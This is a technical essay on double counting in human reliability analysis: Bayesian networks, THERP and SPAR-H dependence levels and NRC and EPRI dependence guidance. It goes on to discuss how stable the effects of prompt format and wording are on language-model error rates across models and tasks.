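Groth and Mosleh (2012), in *Deriving causal Bayesian networks from human reliability analysis data*, published a method that relies less on an existing formula. The dissertation behind it gives a worked example, which uses Groth's nine merged factors and the same 158 human errors. These are the resulting tables:

| Factor | Factors pointing to it | Probability that it was inadequate |
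|---|---|---|
| Training | None | 0.37 |
| Organisational culture | None | 0.48 |
| Resources | None | 0.40 |
| Team | None | 0.46 |
| Knowledge | None | 0.53 |
| Machine | Organisational culture | 0.36 if culture was inadequate, 0.62 if adequate |
| Attitude | Knowledge | 0.47 if knowledge was inadequate, 0.87 if adequate |
| Complexity | Organisational culture, resources | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Loads and perceptions | Training, team, attitude, machine, complexity | 0.41 in every case |

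The last row, the crew's load, matters most for double counting because it covers both time pressure and stress. Five factors point to it, so its table has 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Groth's equations for turning correlations into probabilities covered at most three factors, so she gave all 32 combinations the same probability, 0.41, until more data became available. The five arrows therefore have no effect on any calculation. For example, entering high complexity does not change the probability for the crew's load, although the two were correlated.

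The table for attitude has the opposite fault. Groth's conversion equations require ordinary correlations, but she used tetrachoric ones. The table's values of 0.47 and 0.87 imply an ordinary correlation of −0.42, almost the same as the tetrachoric correlation of −0.434. A proper conversion would give about 0.54 and 0.80, so the network overstates the difference that knowledge makes by roughly half.

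The link between knowledge and attitude may exist only in the error reports. Knowledgeable people with good attitudes may make few errors, and so seldom appear in those reports.

To put numbers on the link from the factors to error, Groth proposed using Bayes' theorem, which turns the frequency of a combination among errors into the probability of an error given that combination. The invented population shows why this also needs data on successes, which she lacked. Both conditions were present in 71% of the errors, and 0.48% of all attempts ended in error. If both were also present in 13% of the successes, as they were, then

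0.0048 × 0.71 / (0.0048 × 0.71 + 0.9952 × 0.13) = 0.026

which is the true 0.025 apart from rounding. If they had been present in half of the successes, the same error reports would imply an error probability of only 0.007.

Groth's example shows that a network can be built from error reports, but it does not yet provide a corrected error probability for a crew that is short of time and under stress.

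### The size of the error table

More data would help, but a full error table needs an enormous amount. With eight factors of three levels each, the table has 3⁸ = 6,561 rows. If the error probability averaged 1%, observing about ten errors in each row would take some 6.6 million attempts. SPAR-H's actual levels for diagnosis make even more combinations, 32,400. Experts could not carefully judge thousands of rows either.

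An analyst can shrink the table by inserting intermediate variables. For example, they might summarise time, stress and complexity in a three-level variable called "strain", do the same for another three factors, and summarise the last two in a third variable. The summaries need tables of 27, 27 and 9 rows. Error then depends only on the three summaries, so its table has 27 rows, and the four tables have 90 rows in total.

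The saving comes from assuming that time, stress and complexity affect error only through the level of strain. If a calm crew with too little time and a frightened crew with plenty of time both have moderate strain, the network must give them the same error probability and predict that a confusing display harms them equally. It cannot represent a display that mainly harms crews who have no time to read it twice.

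The best-known shortcut is the noisy-OR. It treats each adverse condition as a separate possible cause of error, which succeeds or fails in producing one independently of the others:

error probability = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

Here *p*₀ is the error probability under ordinary conditions, and every other *p* is the chance that one adverse condition produces an error. If each of the eight factors has one ordinary level and two adverse levels, the analyst needs 17 numbers (*p*₀ and one for each of the 16 adverse levels) instead of 6,561.

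In the running example, *p*₀ is 0.001. Short time and stress each have a *p* of about 0.004, which gives the correct 0.005 when either is present alone. For both together, the noisy-OR gives

1 − 0.999 × 0.996 × 0.996 = 0.009

but the true figure is 0.025. This is the same calculation as the first part of the IDHEAS-ECA formula, so the result is close to a sum. It allows short time and stress to occur together as often as they do in reality. The independence it brings back concerns how they produce errors.

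A logistic table also needs one number for each adverse level, but it multiplies the odds. It gives 0.0246 for the crew facing both conditions, which is nearly right because the effects in this population multiply. A third approach is to ask experts about a few rows and interpolate the rest. Each of these shortcuts is a combination rule, and choosing one raises the same question as choosing between a sum and a product. The network's advantage is that the analyst can apply the rule to most of the table and replace particular rows where there are data, such as the observed error rate for crews who are both stressed and short of time.

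In their 2015 review of how the field uses these networks, Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang likewise called for more systematic ways to combine cognitive theory, data and expert judgement, and for research on algorithms that reduce the number of relationships experts have to judge.

### Testing a network

Later work has concentrated on better justifying the arrows in these networks. Zwirglmaier and colleagues (2017) criticised existing methods because they lacked causal structure and used numbers that users could not trace, and developed a way to map the causal paths that lead to a failure. Levine and colleagues used it to build a network in which factors lead to failure mechanisms, such as a missed cue, which then lead to the ways a crew can fail. If short time and stress act through different mechanisms, such a network can show this, but it has more tables to fill than a network that links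 the factors directly to error.

A plausible diagram can still give wrong probabilities. Levine's 2025 dissertation aims to produce validated networks and uses the outputs of the methods tested in the US HRA Empirical Study. Agreement with other methods' predictions would show that a network is consistent with them, including any double counting they share, while agreement with the number of simulator crews that failed would be evidence of accuracy. The causal model that Yao and colleagues published in 2026 also needs to be tested against crew failures, because its directions of influence start from judgements. Data for such tests are still scarce, as Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *InSight-R* for all five mental and team functions that IDHEAS-ECA covers.

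An experiment could check whether short time and stress are being counted twice without testing all 6,561 rows. In the worked case, the crew's disputed failure probability is 0.5 if stress adds to the risk separately and 0.1 if the time multiplier already includes its effect. Testing ten crews under both conditions would usually be enough to distinguish these values. If the true probability is 0.1, three or more crews will fail only 7% of the time, and if it is 0.5, two or fewer will fail only 5% of the time. An experimenter can cut the time available to exactly what the diagnosis requires, but can't easily reproduce the stress, because a crew in a simulator knows that no radioactive release is coming.

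## Double counting between factor ratings and dependence between actions

The calculations so far have dealt with one action at a time, but most accidents require several failures. At Macondo, for example, the later the crew noticed oil and gas entering the well, the less time they had to close the blowout preventer. To find how often two actions both fail, an analyst calculates

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

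Dependence between actions means that failure at one action raises the chance of failure at a later one. If two actions are independent and each has an error probability of 0.001, both fail once in a million attempts. If failing the first raises the error probability of the second to 0.5, both fail once in 2,000 attempts.

Analysts often adjust for dependence after rating the factors for each action. A single cause can then raise the estimate twice, once as a factor and once as dependence.

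### THERP's five levels

THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, *p* is the second action's error probability before allowing for dependence, and the formulas give its error probability after the first action fails.

| Level | Formula | If *p* is 0.001 | If *p* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.098 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 0.144 | 0.186 |
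| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle formulas all have the form *d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*, where *d* is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. *d* can be read as the chance that the first failure leads to the second. Otherwise, the second action fails with its usual probability, *p*. When *p* is small, *d* determines almost the whole result. Even low dependence gives at least 0.05, which makes an error probability of 0.001 about 51 times as large. The values of *d* come from judgement, not from counts of failures.

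SPAR-H uses the same five levels. To choose one, the analyst considers whether the two actions share a crew and a location, whether they are close together in time, and whether the crew receives additional cues in between. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain that these questions are meant to identify crews likely to keep the same idea of what is happening. Analysts may depart from the prescribed level if they can justify another.

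SPAR-H also requires analysts to assign at least moderate dependence to the third error in a series and at least high dependence to the fourth. Whaley and Kelly found that analysts were misapplying this rule. It concerns people who check an operator's work while standing beside the operator, and it does not apply to a failure merely because it is the third in an accident sequence. Misapplying the rule can raise an error probability from 0.051 to 0.144.

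### One failure, two adjustments

Suppose a crew has failed at one action and must now carry out another, whose nominal error probability is 0.001. The failure used up time, so the analyst rates available time as barely adequate, with a multiplier of 10. It also frightened the crew, so the analyst rates stress as extreme, with a multiplier of 5. Together, the multipliers raise the error probability to 0.05. The analyst then decides that the second action depends on the first, because the failure left the crew hurried and frightened, and applies a THERP dependence formula as well.

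With low dependence, the result is 0.098. The factors alone gave 0.05, and low dependence applied to the original 0.001 would have given 0.051. Either adjustment alone would have counted the consequences of the first failure once, and the two happen to give nearly the same estimate here, so making both nearly doubles it.

With high dependence, the formula gives 0.50 from a starting value of 0.001 and 0.53 from a starting value of 0.05. Raising the factors first increases the result by only 5%, because high dependence alone already puts the chance of failure at about a half. If the level of dependence is right, double counting therefore matters most where the analyst judges dependence to be weak.

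The opposite is true if the factors are right and the dependence is superfluous. If the first failure affects the second action only through lost time and stress, the correct value is 0.05 whatever level of dependence the analyst chooses. Assuming low dependence then makes the estimate about twice the correct value, and assuming high dependence makes it more than ten times the correct value.

An analyst can even count a shortage of time three times, through the time multiplier, the stress multiplier and the dependence adjustment. If the time multiplier already covers the crew's stress, the correct error probability is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Adding a stress multiplier and low dependence raises it to 0.098, almost ten times as much.

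### Two actions under the same conditions

Two failures can also go together when the first has no effect on the second. Suppose each crew in the invented population performs two actions under the same conditions, and that the outcome of the first makes no difference to the second. Each action has an average error probability of 0.0048. But crews who fail the first action are not average crews. About 71% of them are both short of time and stressed, 14% face one of the two conditions and 15% face neither. Their chance of failing the second action is

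0.71 × 0.025 + 0.14 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.0186

which is nearly four times the average. (It matches the earlier figure for crews who are short of time only by coincidence.) The first failure is evidence that conditions are bad, and the bad conditions make the second failure more likely.

This dependence disappears once the analyst knows the conditions. A crew that is short of time and stressed fails the second action with a probability of 0.025, whether or not it failed the first. Applying low dependence to that figure raises it to 0.074, about three times the correct value.

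If the analyst does not know the conditions, ignoring dependence is also a mistake. Multiplying the two average error probabilities gives a 0.000023 probability that both actions fail, when the true figure is 0.000089. Assuming low dependence overcorrects, putting the probability that the second action fails once the first has failed at 0.055 instead of 0.0186. The Bayesian network for this population needs no dependence formula, only a second error variable with arrows from the same two variables as the first and no arrow from the first error.

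Whaley and Kelly's definition of dependence covers two different situations. They describe dependence as one event affecting the likelihood of another, but their formula requires only that the probability of both events differ from the product of their separate probabilities. Two failures with a shared cause satisfy the formula even though neither affects the other.

In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) distinguish the case where actions share procedures or cues from the similar case where the first failure itself raises stress and time pressure. They apply their network to a station blackout, in which a plant loses its AC power and operators must perform a series of actions as stress and workload increase. An analyst can rate stress separately for each action in such a sequence, but the later ratings must account for the effects of earlier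 failures.

### Dependence as a persistent wrong idea

Whaley and Kelly note that many sources, including THERP, cite increased stress, time pressure and complexity as causes of dependence. In their view, an analyst who has already accounted for these in the SPAR-H ratings should not usually add a dependence adjustment for the same reasons. Anyone who does must explain what dependence the ratings have left out.

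They leave the dependence adjustment to cover misdiagnosis, poor situation awareness, organisational beliefs and biases, and mental shortcuts. All of these involve a mistaken understanding that lasts from one action to the next, much as an earlier error can remain in the text an AI agent works from. Whaley and Kelly draw on research into how people make sense of events. People fit new information into their existing explanation and change that explanation only when the information conflicts with it strongly enough.

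The reason for the first failure therefore matters. If an operator understood the situation but pressed the wrong button, Whaley and Kelly treat a later failure as independent. A misunderstanding makes a later failure more likely until new information corrects the operator's understanding. A shift change or a long delay may help, but neither guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief.

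THERP applies dependence to small steps within a task, such as turning switches, and analysts have to justify treating those steps as independent. SPAR-H applies the same formulas to whole actions, each made up of many steps. Whaley and Kelly think independence is more likely at that level, so the analyst has to justify dependence instead.

Their guidance could still lead to double counting. Their list of "compelling reasons", which the analyst uses to decide whether dependence is present, includes time demand, workload and task complexity. They rule out an adjustment for causes that the factors already cover only in the next step, so an analyst who stops before it will count those causes twice.

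They illustrate the approach with a real event at a shut-down pressurised-water reactor. A test of the generator's voltage regulator disturbed the electrical supply, a relief valve opened and stayed open, and about 2,000 gallons of cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. The NRC's risk assessment considered what would have happened if they had not recognised the leak. In that case, they would have had 70 minutes to start injecting water and prevent damage to the core.

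Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between these two failures because they judge that alarms would have been enough to make the crew reconsider. The alarms would have gone off as the water level fell and the pumps that cool the reactor began to draw in vapour.

That is plausible, but the estimate is very sensitive to it. In their scenario, the crew might have missed the leak because they disbelieved the falling level readings, and a crew that has explained away one reading may explain away an alarm too. If the injection has an error probability of 0.001 and one crew in 20 would dismiss the alarms and fail to inject, the probability rises to 0.051. Moving from zero to low dependence therefore raises the estimate about fiftyfold, far more than the doubling from counting lost time twice.

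### Dependence as a changed context

The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), defines dependence as the way the first failure changes the context of the second action, not as what is left over after the factors are accounted for. The analyst first looks for links between the actions: the same functions or systems, closeness in time, or the same personnel, location or procedure. For each link, the analyst then asks what the first failure would change.

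In a quick screening analysis, each change has an impact value. These are some of them:

| Change caused by the first failure | Impact value |
|---|---|
| Greater time pressure or mental fatigue | 0.002 |
| Time available falls to between two and three times the time required | 0.01 |
| Time available falls to between one and two times the time required | 0.1 |
| Same crew carries a wrong understanding into the second action | 0.3 |

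The analyst combines these with the second action's individual error probability, which is its probability without the effect of the first failure:

error probability after a first failure = 1 − (1 − individual probability) × (1 − impact 1) × (1 − impact 2) × …

The method's arithmetic resembles THERP's, although the NRC presents the method as one that does not use THERP's five levels. With a single impact value of 0.05, the formula is the same as THERP's for low dependence, and with a value of 0.5 it is the same as THERP's for high dependence. Unlike in THERP, the analyst has to name a consequence of the first failure to justify each value, and some of the values are much smaller than 0.05.

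Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions as dependence if they would have existed without the first failure. If a crew was badly trained before the accident began, analysts should include the poor training in the individual probabilities of both actions. If the first failure cost the crew ten minutes, the lost time is a dependence effect, and analysts must not also include it in the second action's individual probability.

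This can lead SPAR-H users to count the same factors twice, because Kichline and colleagues allow analysts to apply the screening to error probabilities from other methods. In the example above, the SPAR-H rating of 0.05 already included the lost time and the stress. Combining it with impact values of 0.1 for the lost time and 0.002 for the time pressure gives 0.147. Starting from the intended 0.001 instead gives 0.103.

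The methods also differ in how much lost time raises the error probability. For an action whose available time has fallen to exactly the time required, the impact value of 0.1 raises the nominal probability from 0.001 to about 0.101, while SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 raises it only to 0.01. For a diagnosis with a nominal probability of 0.01, the results are close, at 0.109 and 0.1. The impact value adds about 0.1 in both cases, which is a much larger relative increase for the more reliable task.

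The screening values can overlap with one another as well. A wrong understanding of the situation can appear under the same systems (0.3), the same personnel (0.3) and the same procedure (0.35), and the analyst assesses each link separately. If all three entries describe one mistaken belief, the formula gives

1 − 0.999 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.68

although the largest of the three would give only 0.35. Kichline and colleagues provide a summary table in which analysts can look for factors they have counted twice, but no rule for deciding when two entries describe the same belief.

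In the detailed analysis, the analyst accounts for dependence by worsening the second action's factors to reflect the first failure, or adding new ones, and then recalculating the action's error probability with IDHEAS-ECA. The new probability replaces the old one, so there is no separate dependence adjustment in which the analyst could count the lost time again. The analyst can still count the same effect under more than one factor, as before. The NRC invited public comment on the guidance in November 2025, with a deadline in January 2026 (*Research Information Letter Report*, 2025).

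### What remains after the factors are rated

The two sets of guidance assign the same links to different parts of the calculation:

| Link between the failures | Whaley and Kelly | Kichline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poor training that affects both actions | Factors for both actions | Factors for both actions |
| Time lost or stress caused by the first failure | Factors for the second action | Dependence |
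| Wrong diagnosis carried over | Dependence | Dependence |

Either arrangement can work if the analyst follows it throughout. But in the middle row, an analyst who takes the factor ratings from one arrangement and the dependence effects from the other will count the lost time and the stress twice.

They also differ about new information. For Whaley and Kelly, a sufficiently strong cue from any source ends the dependence. When the same crew makes both diagnoses, Kichline and colleagues accept new cues as a reason to discount a wrong understanding only if there are additional people to detect them and enough time. Their example of a mistaken belief that persisted is Three Mile Island, where the operators did not add water because they did not think the reactor needed it.

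A method's list of factors also affects what is left to treat as dependence. SPAR-H has no factor for a mistaken diagnosis, so Whaley and Kelly need a separate adjustment for it. IDHEAS-ECA can represent the same mistake through its factor for familiarity with the scenario.

Paglioni and Groth (2022), in *Dependency definitions for quantitative human reliability analysis*, hold that analysts need to understand the dependency structures among failures and causal factors to quantify either. They observe that most methods still use THERP's framework. Their later *Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis* (2024) says the field has relied on key parts of THERP for nearly 60 years. Treating factors and failures as one structure is the right approach, because a dependence level such as "low" does not record whether the analyst chose it for lost time or for a wrong diagnosis.

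The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, instead models the shared cause as a separate event. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts group actions that a single mental failure could defeat and write down how it would do so. Analysts then add that failure to the plant's risk model as one event that makes every action in the group fail. If the actions' own probabilities of mental failure are within a factor of ten of one another, analysts assign the event the lowest one.

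Suppose two actions have mental failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The shared event has a probability of 0.001, so both actions fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. If the analyst also leaves the full 0.001 in the first action's own probability, the model counts that failure twice. This doubles the estimate for the first action alone but hardly changes the chance that both fail. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but wanted better documentation of the basis for identifying the groups.

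As a further safeguard, many analysts set a minimum probability for several failures occurring together. Whaley and colleagues report that the usual recommendation of 0.00001 was mainly meant to make analysts think about dependence, and that analysts may use a lower figure with good reason. For the same purpose, EPRI's method includes a separate event to cover causes that the analyst has not identified.

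Some dependence would remain even if no mistaken belief carried over, because crews with the same ratings still differ. Suppose the ratings give an error probability of 0.05 for each of two actions, but half of the crews communicate well and fail 1% of the time, while the other half fail 9% of the time. Nine out of ten crews who fail the first action come from the weaker half, so their chance of failing the second is

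0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.082

Ignoring dependence would give 0.05, and THERP's low-dependence level would give 0.098. A better rating of communication would reduce this dependence, but an analyst who cannot observe how well a crew communicates has to account for the dependence separately.

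## Whether prompt format and wording act independently of model and task

Evaluators can give an AI model the same task thousands of times and choose the conditions themselves. Two conditions then occur together only when the evaluator combines them, so co-occurrence cannot inflate a multiplier as it can in event reports. But a condition's effect may still depend on the model, the task or the other conditions, and its multiplier would then be unreliable when those change.

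The prompt is the text the model receives. Its format is its layout, such as punctuation, capital letters or a required output structure, and its wording is how it phrases the request. It may also include worked examples, which are solved cases placed before the question. Sampling settings, mainly temperature, control how randomly the model selects words. At temperature zero, it always selects the most likely next word.

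A prompt condition with a stable multiplier should change the error rate by about the same ratio in every model and task, or shift the log-odds of error by about the same amount. Suppose a condition raises one model's error rate from 10% to 20%. For a model that normally fails 2% of the time, the same ratio gives 4% and the same log-odds shift gives 4.4%. For a model that fails 40% of the time, the ratio gives 80% and the log-odds shift gives 60%.

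### Formatting effects in 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested equivalent prompt formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The ten formats for each task differed only in details such as separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. The models were several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, now long superseded. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. The gaps persisted in larger models and with more worked examples.

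The direction of an effect could even change with the task. In one of Sclar and colleagues' examples, writing the labels in capitals instead of lower case multiplied the odds of error by 1.6. In another, changing initial capitals to full capitals multiplied them by 0.75. They picked these cases to illustrate large effects, but their wider analysis of 31 tasks on one model is consistent with them. Three of the six formatting features they varied, including capitals, almost never predicted accuracy on their own.

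They also made two small changes to the format in succession and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as would be expected if each format's accuracy were random. If each change had a fixed effect and the two changes involved different features, accuracy would move in the same direction about half the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because they tested each format on 250 examples, and the resulting noise would also push the share towards a third.

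Format rankings correlated only weakly between models. When either LLaMA-2 13B or LLaMA-2 70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the result reversed by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

### Small average effects and unstable answers

Rewording prompts affects newer models much less on some tests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave three models 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using four prompts and three temperatures. Eight runs of each combination produced 57,600 answers. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts, so the error rate with the worst prompt was only 1.10 times the rate with the best. The prompt and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while the interaction between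 question and model accounted for 10.5%.

A small average effect can hide opposite effects in different models. Messing also studied judges (models that grade other models' answers) on a safety benchmark. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. A wording that made one judge stricter evidently did not make the others stricter, so a single multiplier for that wording would be wrong for each judge.

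*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested rougher changes on GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning), Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. For four of the eight models, the table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
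| Typos, spacing and other word-level noise | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding with quotation marks, spaces or new lines | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise comes closest to a stable effect, raising the error rate by 6.5 to 9.4 points in all eight models. But a seven-point increase multiplies an error rate of 10% by 1.7 and one of 40% by only 1.2, and the odds ratios also differ, at 1.8 and 1.3. The effect of padding is not stable on any scale, since padding barely affects GPT-5 but raises Llama 3.1 8B's error rate by over 20 points.

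Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results, and over a quarter in the commercial models', to changes in the prompt. These figures reflect how often the same question changes between right and wrong, so they need not contradict Messing's 2.7%. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two prompts. It gets six right under both, two more only under the first and another two only under the second. Its accuracy is 80% under each prompt, so the choice of prompt has no effect on the error rate, but by their measure the prompt accounts for 63% of the variance.

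They ran each prompt once and acknowledge that their figure is an upper limit, because some answers might have changed on a second run of the same prompt. An evaluator can ignore changes that cancel out when estimating an error rate over many questions, but not when estimating the chance of failure at a particular task.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score answers. Some common methods compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, and others search its output for an exact string. Both can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt leads the model to express it differently.

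One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and replaced the original scoring methods with a judge model that was given the correct answer. Under the original scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on MATH, where the original scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

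This is strong evidence that rigid scoring caused much of the variation on these benchmarks. This can happen easily. One of Messing's prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance attributed to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

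Better scoring does not make the individual answers stable, though. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% of the questions kept the same verdict throughout, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. With the judge, the ranking correlation for the four open models on GPQA was still only 0.50. (It was 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the three commercial ones are easier to tell apart from the rest.)

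Using a judge also adds a prompt whose wording may matter. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this point in reply to Hua and colleagues and argues for measuring the judge's own sensitivity. In a small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two wordings on ten questions. The majority verdict stayed the same on eight for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Those judges had to choose the better of two responses, which is harder than checking an answer against a known solution, so the result does not undermine Hua and colleagues' scores on ARC-Challenge.

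The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Romanou and colleagues also found paraphrase nearly harmless in most models. The large losses they measured came mainly from typos and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. If a program must read the model's output, a correct answer in the wrong format is a real failure for the user, and the multiplier for it describes the model and the program together.

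### Two or more conditions at once

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) crossed three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They gave 164 programming problems to five older OpenAI models, once under each of the 27 combinations. For each combination of all three conditions, they added the separate effects to the accuracy of the plain prompt and compared the sum with the actual accuracy.

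GPT-4o-mini scored an average of 7.6 points below what adding the separate effects predicted, and GPT-4o scored 4.2 points below. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored slightly above the prediction, by 1.7 and 1.3 points. The largest gap came when GPT-4o-mini had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, as an expert under moderate urgency. Adding the effects predicted an accuracy of 85.4%, but the model reached 73.2%. Multiplying the odds instead predicts 84.8%, so the choice of scale does not explain the gap.

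But the plain prompt's accuracy has an outsized influence on these figures. Each prediction starts from that accuracy and adds three differences from it, so an error in this measurement enters all eight results twice. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 127 problems with the plain prompt instead of 121, the average interaction would have shrunk from −7.6 points to −0.3. Messing cites work in which accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine points even at temperature zero, so a difference of six problems is quite possible.

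The plain prompt's results look low. Asking for JSON raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3% when it was the only condition, but lowered accuracy on average across all the combinations. For o3-mini, the plain prompt gave 59.8%, while every other combination gave at least 77%. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to the model's hidden reasoning, but their program may also have failed to extract some code from free-form answers. Repeating the plain-prompt runs and manually checking their failures would help show whether the interaction is real.

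Romanou and colleagues also applied pairs of changes to one model, Qwen3-8B, and found losses of up to about 45%. They report that pairs usually do more damage than single changes, but this would be true even if the effects simply added. Their finding that the order of the changes matters is a bigger problem for multipliers, because a product is the same in either order.

In another comparison, word-level noise lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.79 points without an instruction to reason step by step and by 2.38 points with one. Adding the effects of the noise and the instruction would therefore be nearly right. The noise multiplies the error rate by the same factor in both cases only if step-by-step reasoning also cuts the error rate without noise by about 15%.

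### What it costs to detect an interaction

Suppose an evaluator divides *N* attempts equally among the four combinations of two conditions, and *v* is the variance of a single result. The main effect of a condition compares one half of the attempts with the other half. The interaction compares the condition's effect when the second condition is present with its effect when the second is absent, and each of the four averages rests on a quarter of the attempts:

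variance of a main effect = *v* / (*N*/2) + *v* / (*N*/2) = 4*v* / *N*

variance of the interaction = 4 × *v* / (*N*/4) = 16*v* / *N*

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many attempts as detecting a main effect of the same size. With an error rate around 10%, detecting a main effect of three percentage points with 80% probability takes about 3,100 independent attempts, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 12,500. An interaction half that size takes about 50,000. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an older convention that halves the interaction, which makes its estimate as precise as that of a main effect. This doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, because the quantity to detect is also halved.

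Asking the same questions under every condition lowers these numbers, since differences in difficulty cancel out. Running each question several times helps less when estimating an error rate for new questions. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same problem. At those values, three runs of each problem give an effective sample size only 1.03 to 1.4 times that of one run.

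Some repetition is still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination because a single run cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise between runs. Testing only a few wordings also leaves the variance between them uncertain. If wording effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance with three wordings runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With four wordings, the number behind Messing's small prompt effect on MMLU, it runs from about a third to 14 times.

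Five conditions with two levels each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, from which an evaluator can estimate five main effects, ten interactions between pairs and 16 among three or more conditions. With 200 questions and three runs, that is 19,200 answers per model. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) halves the number of combinations to 16 in a study of five changes to model training. However, even the best choice of 16 combinations mixes each pairwise interaction with the three-way interaction among the other conditions. To estimate the pairwise interaction, the evaluator has to assume that the three-way interaction is negligible.

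### Which effects carry over

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, report one of the more encouraging results for transfer between models. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality, and the interaction between prompt and model explained 12.1%. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the prompts' effects on any two models (36.4 / (36.4 + 12.1)).

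For the number of ideas, the prompts explained only 4.2% of the variance and the interaction about 10.8%, which implies a correlation of 0.28. The originality result may also be largely due to some prompts explicitly encouraging creative thinking. It is based on a single task and a creativity score, so it does not provide a multiplier for errors.

Finer choices of wording transfer less well between models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models and found that, for most pairs of models, the prompts' relative performance was only weakly correlated, though the correlation between DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 reached 0.52. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), the adjectives that most influenced one model were nearly unrelated to those that most influenced another, except for two OpenAI models,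 which had a correlation of 0.44. Noise lowers such correlations, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

Prompts that encourage better reasoning tend to help across models, but by different amounts. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), the best of five prompting methods raised average accuracy by 6% across six models. The gain was smaller for o3-mini, which already reasons before answering, and the models' ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks.

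An evaluator can therefore expect typos to hurt performance and an explicit answer format to prevent some scoring failures, whatever the model. The evidence does not support assuming that either effect will be the same size on another model or task, and for punctuation or capitals even the direction of the effect is unreliable. For a paraphrase that keeps the answer format, a multiplier of 1 is a reasonable default for a capable model's average error rate, though GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points shows that this default can be wrong. If a decision depends on the error rate under a particular combination, the evaluator should test the complete prompt on the specific model and tasks.

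## How context length, tools and earlier errors combine in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. At each step the model receives a text called its context, which usually contains the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's own earlier messages. Context length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in this text.

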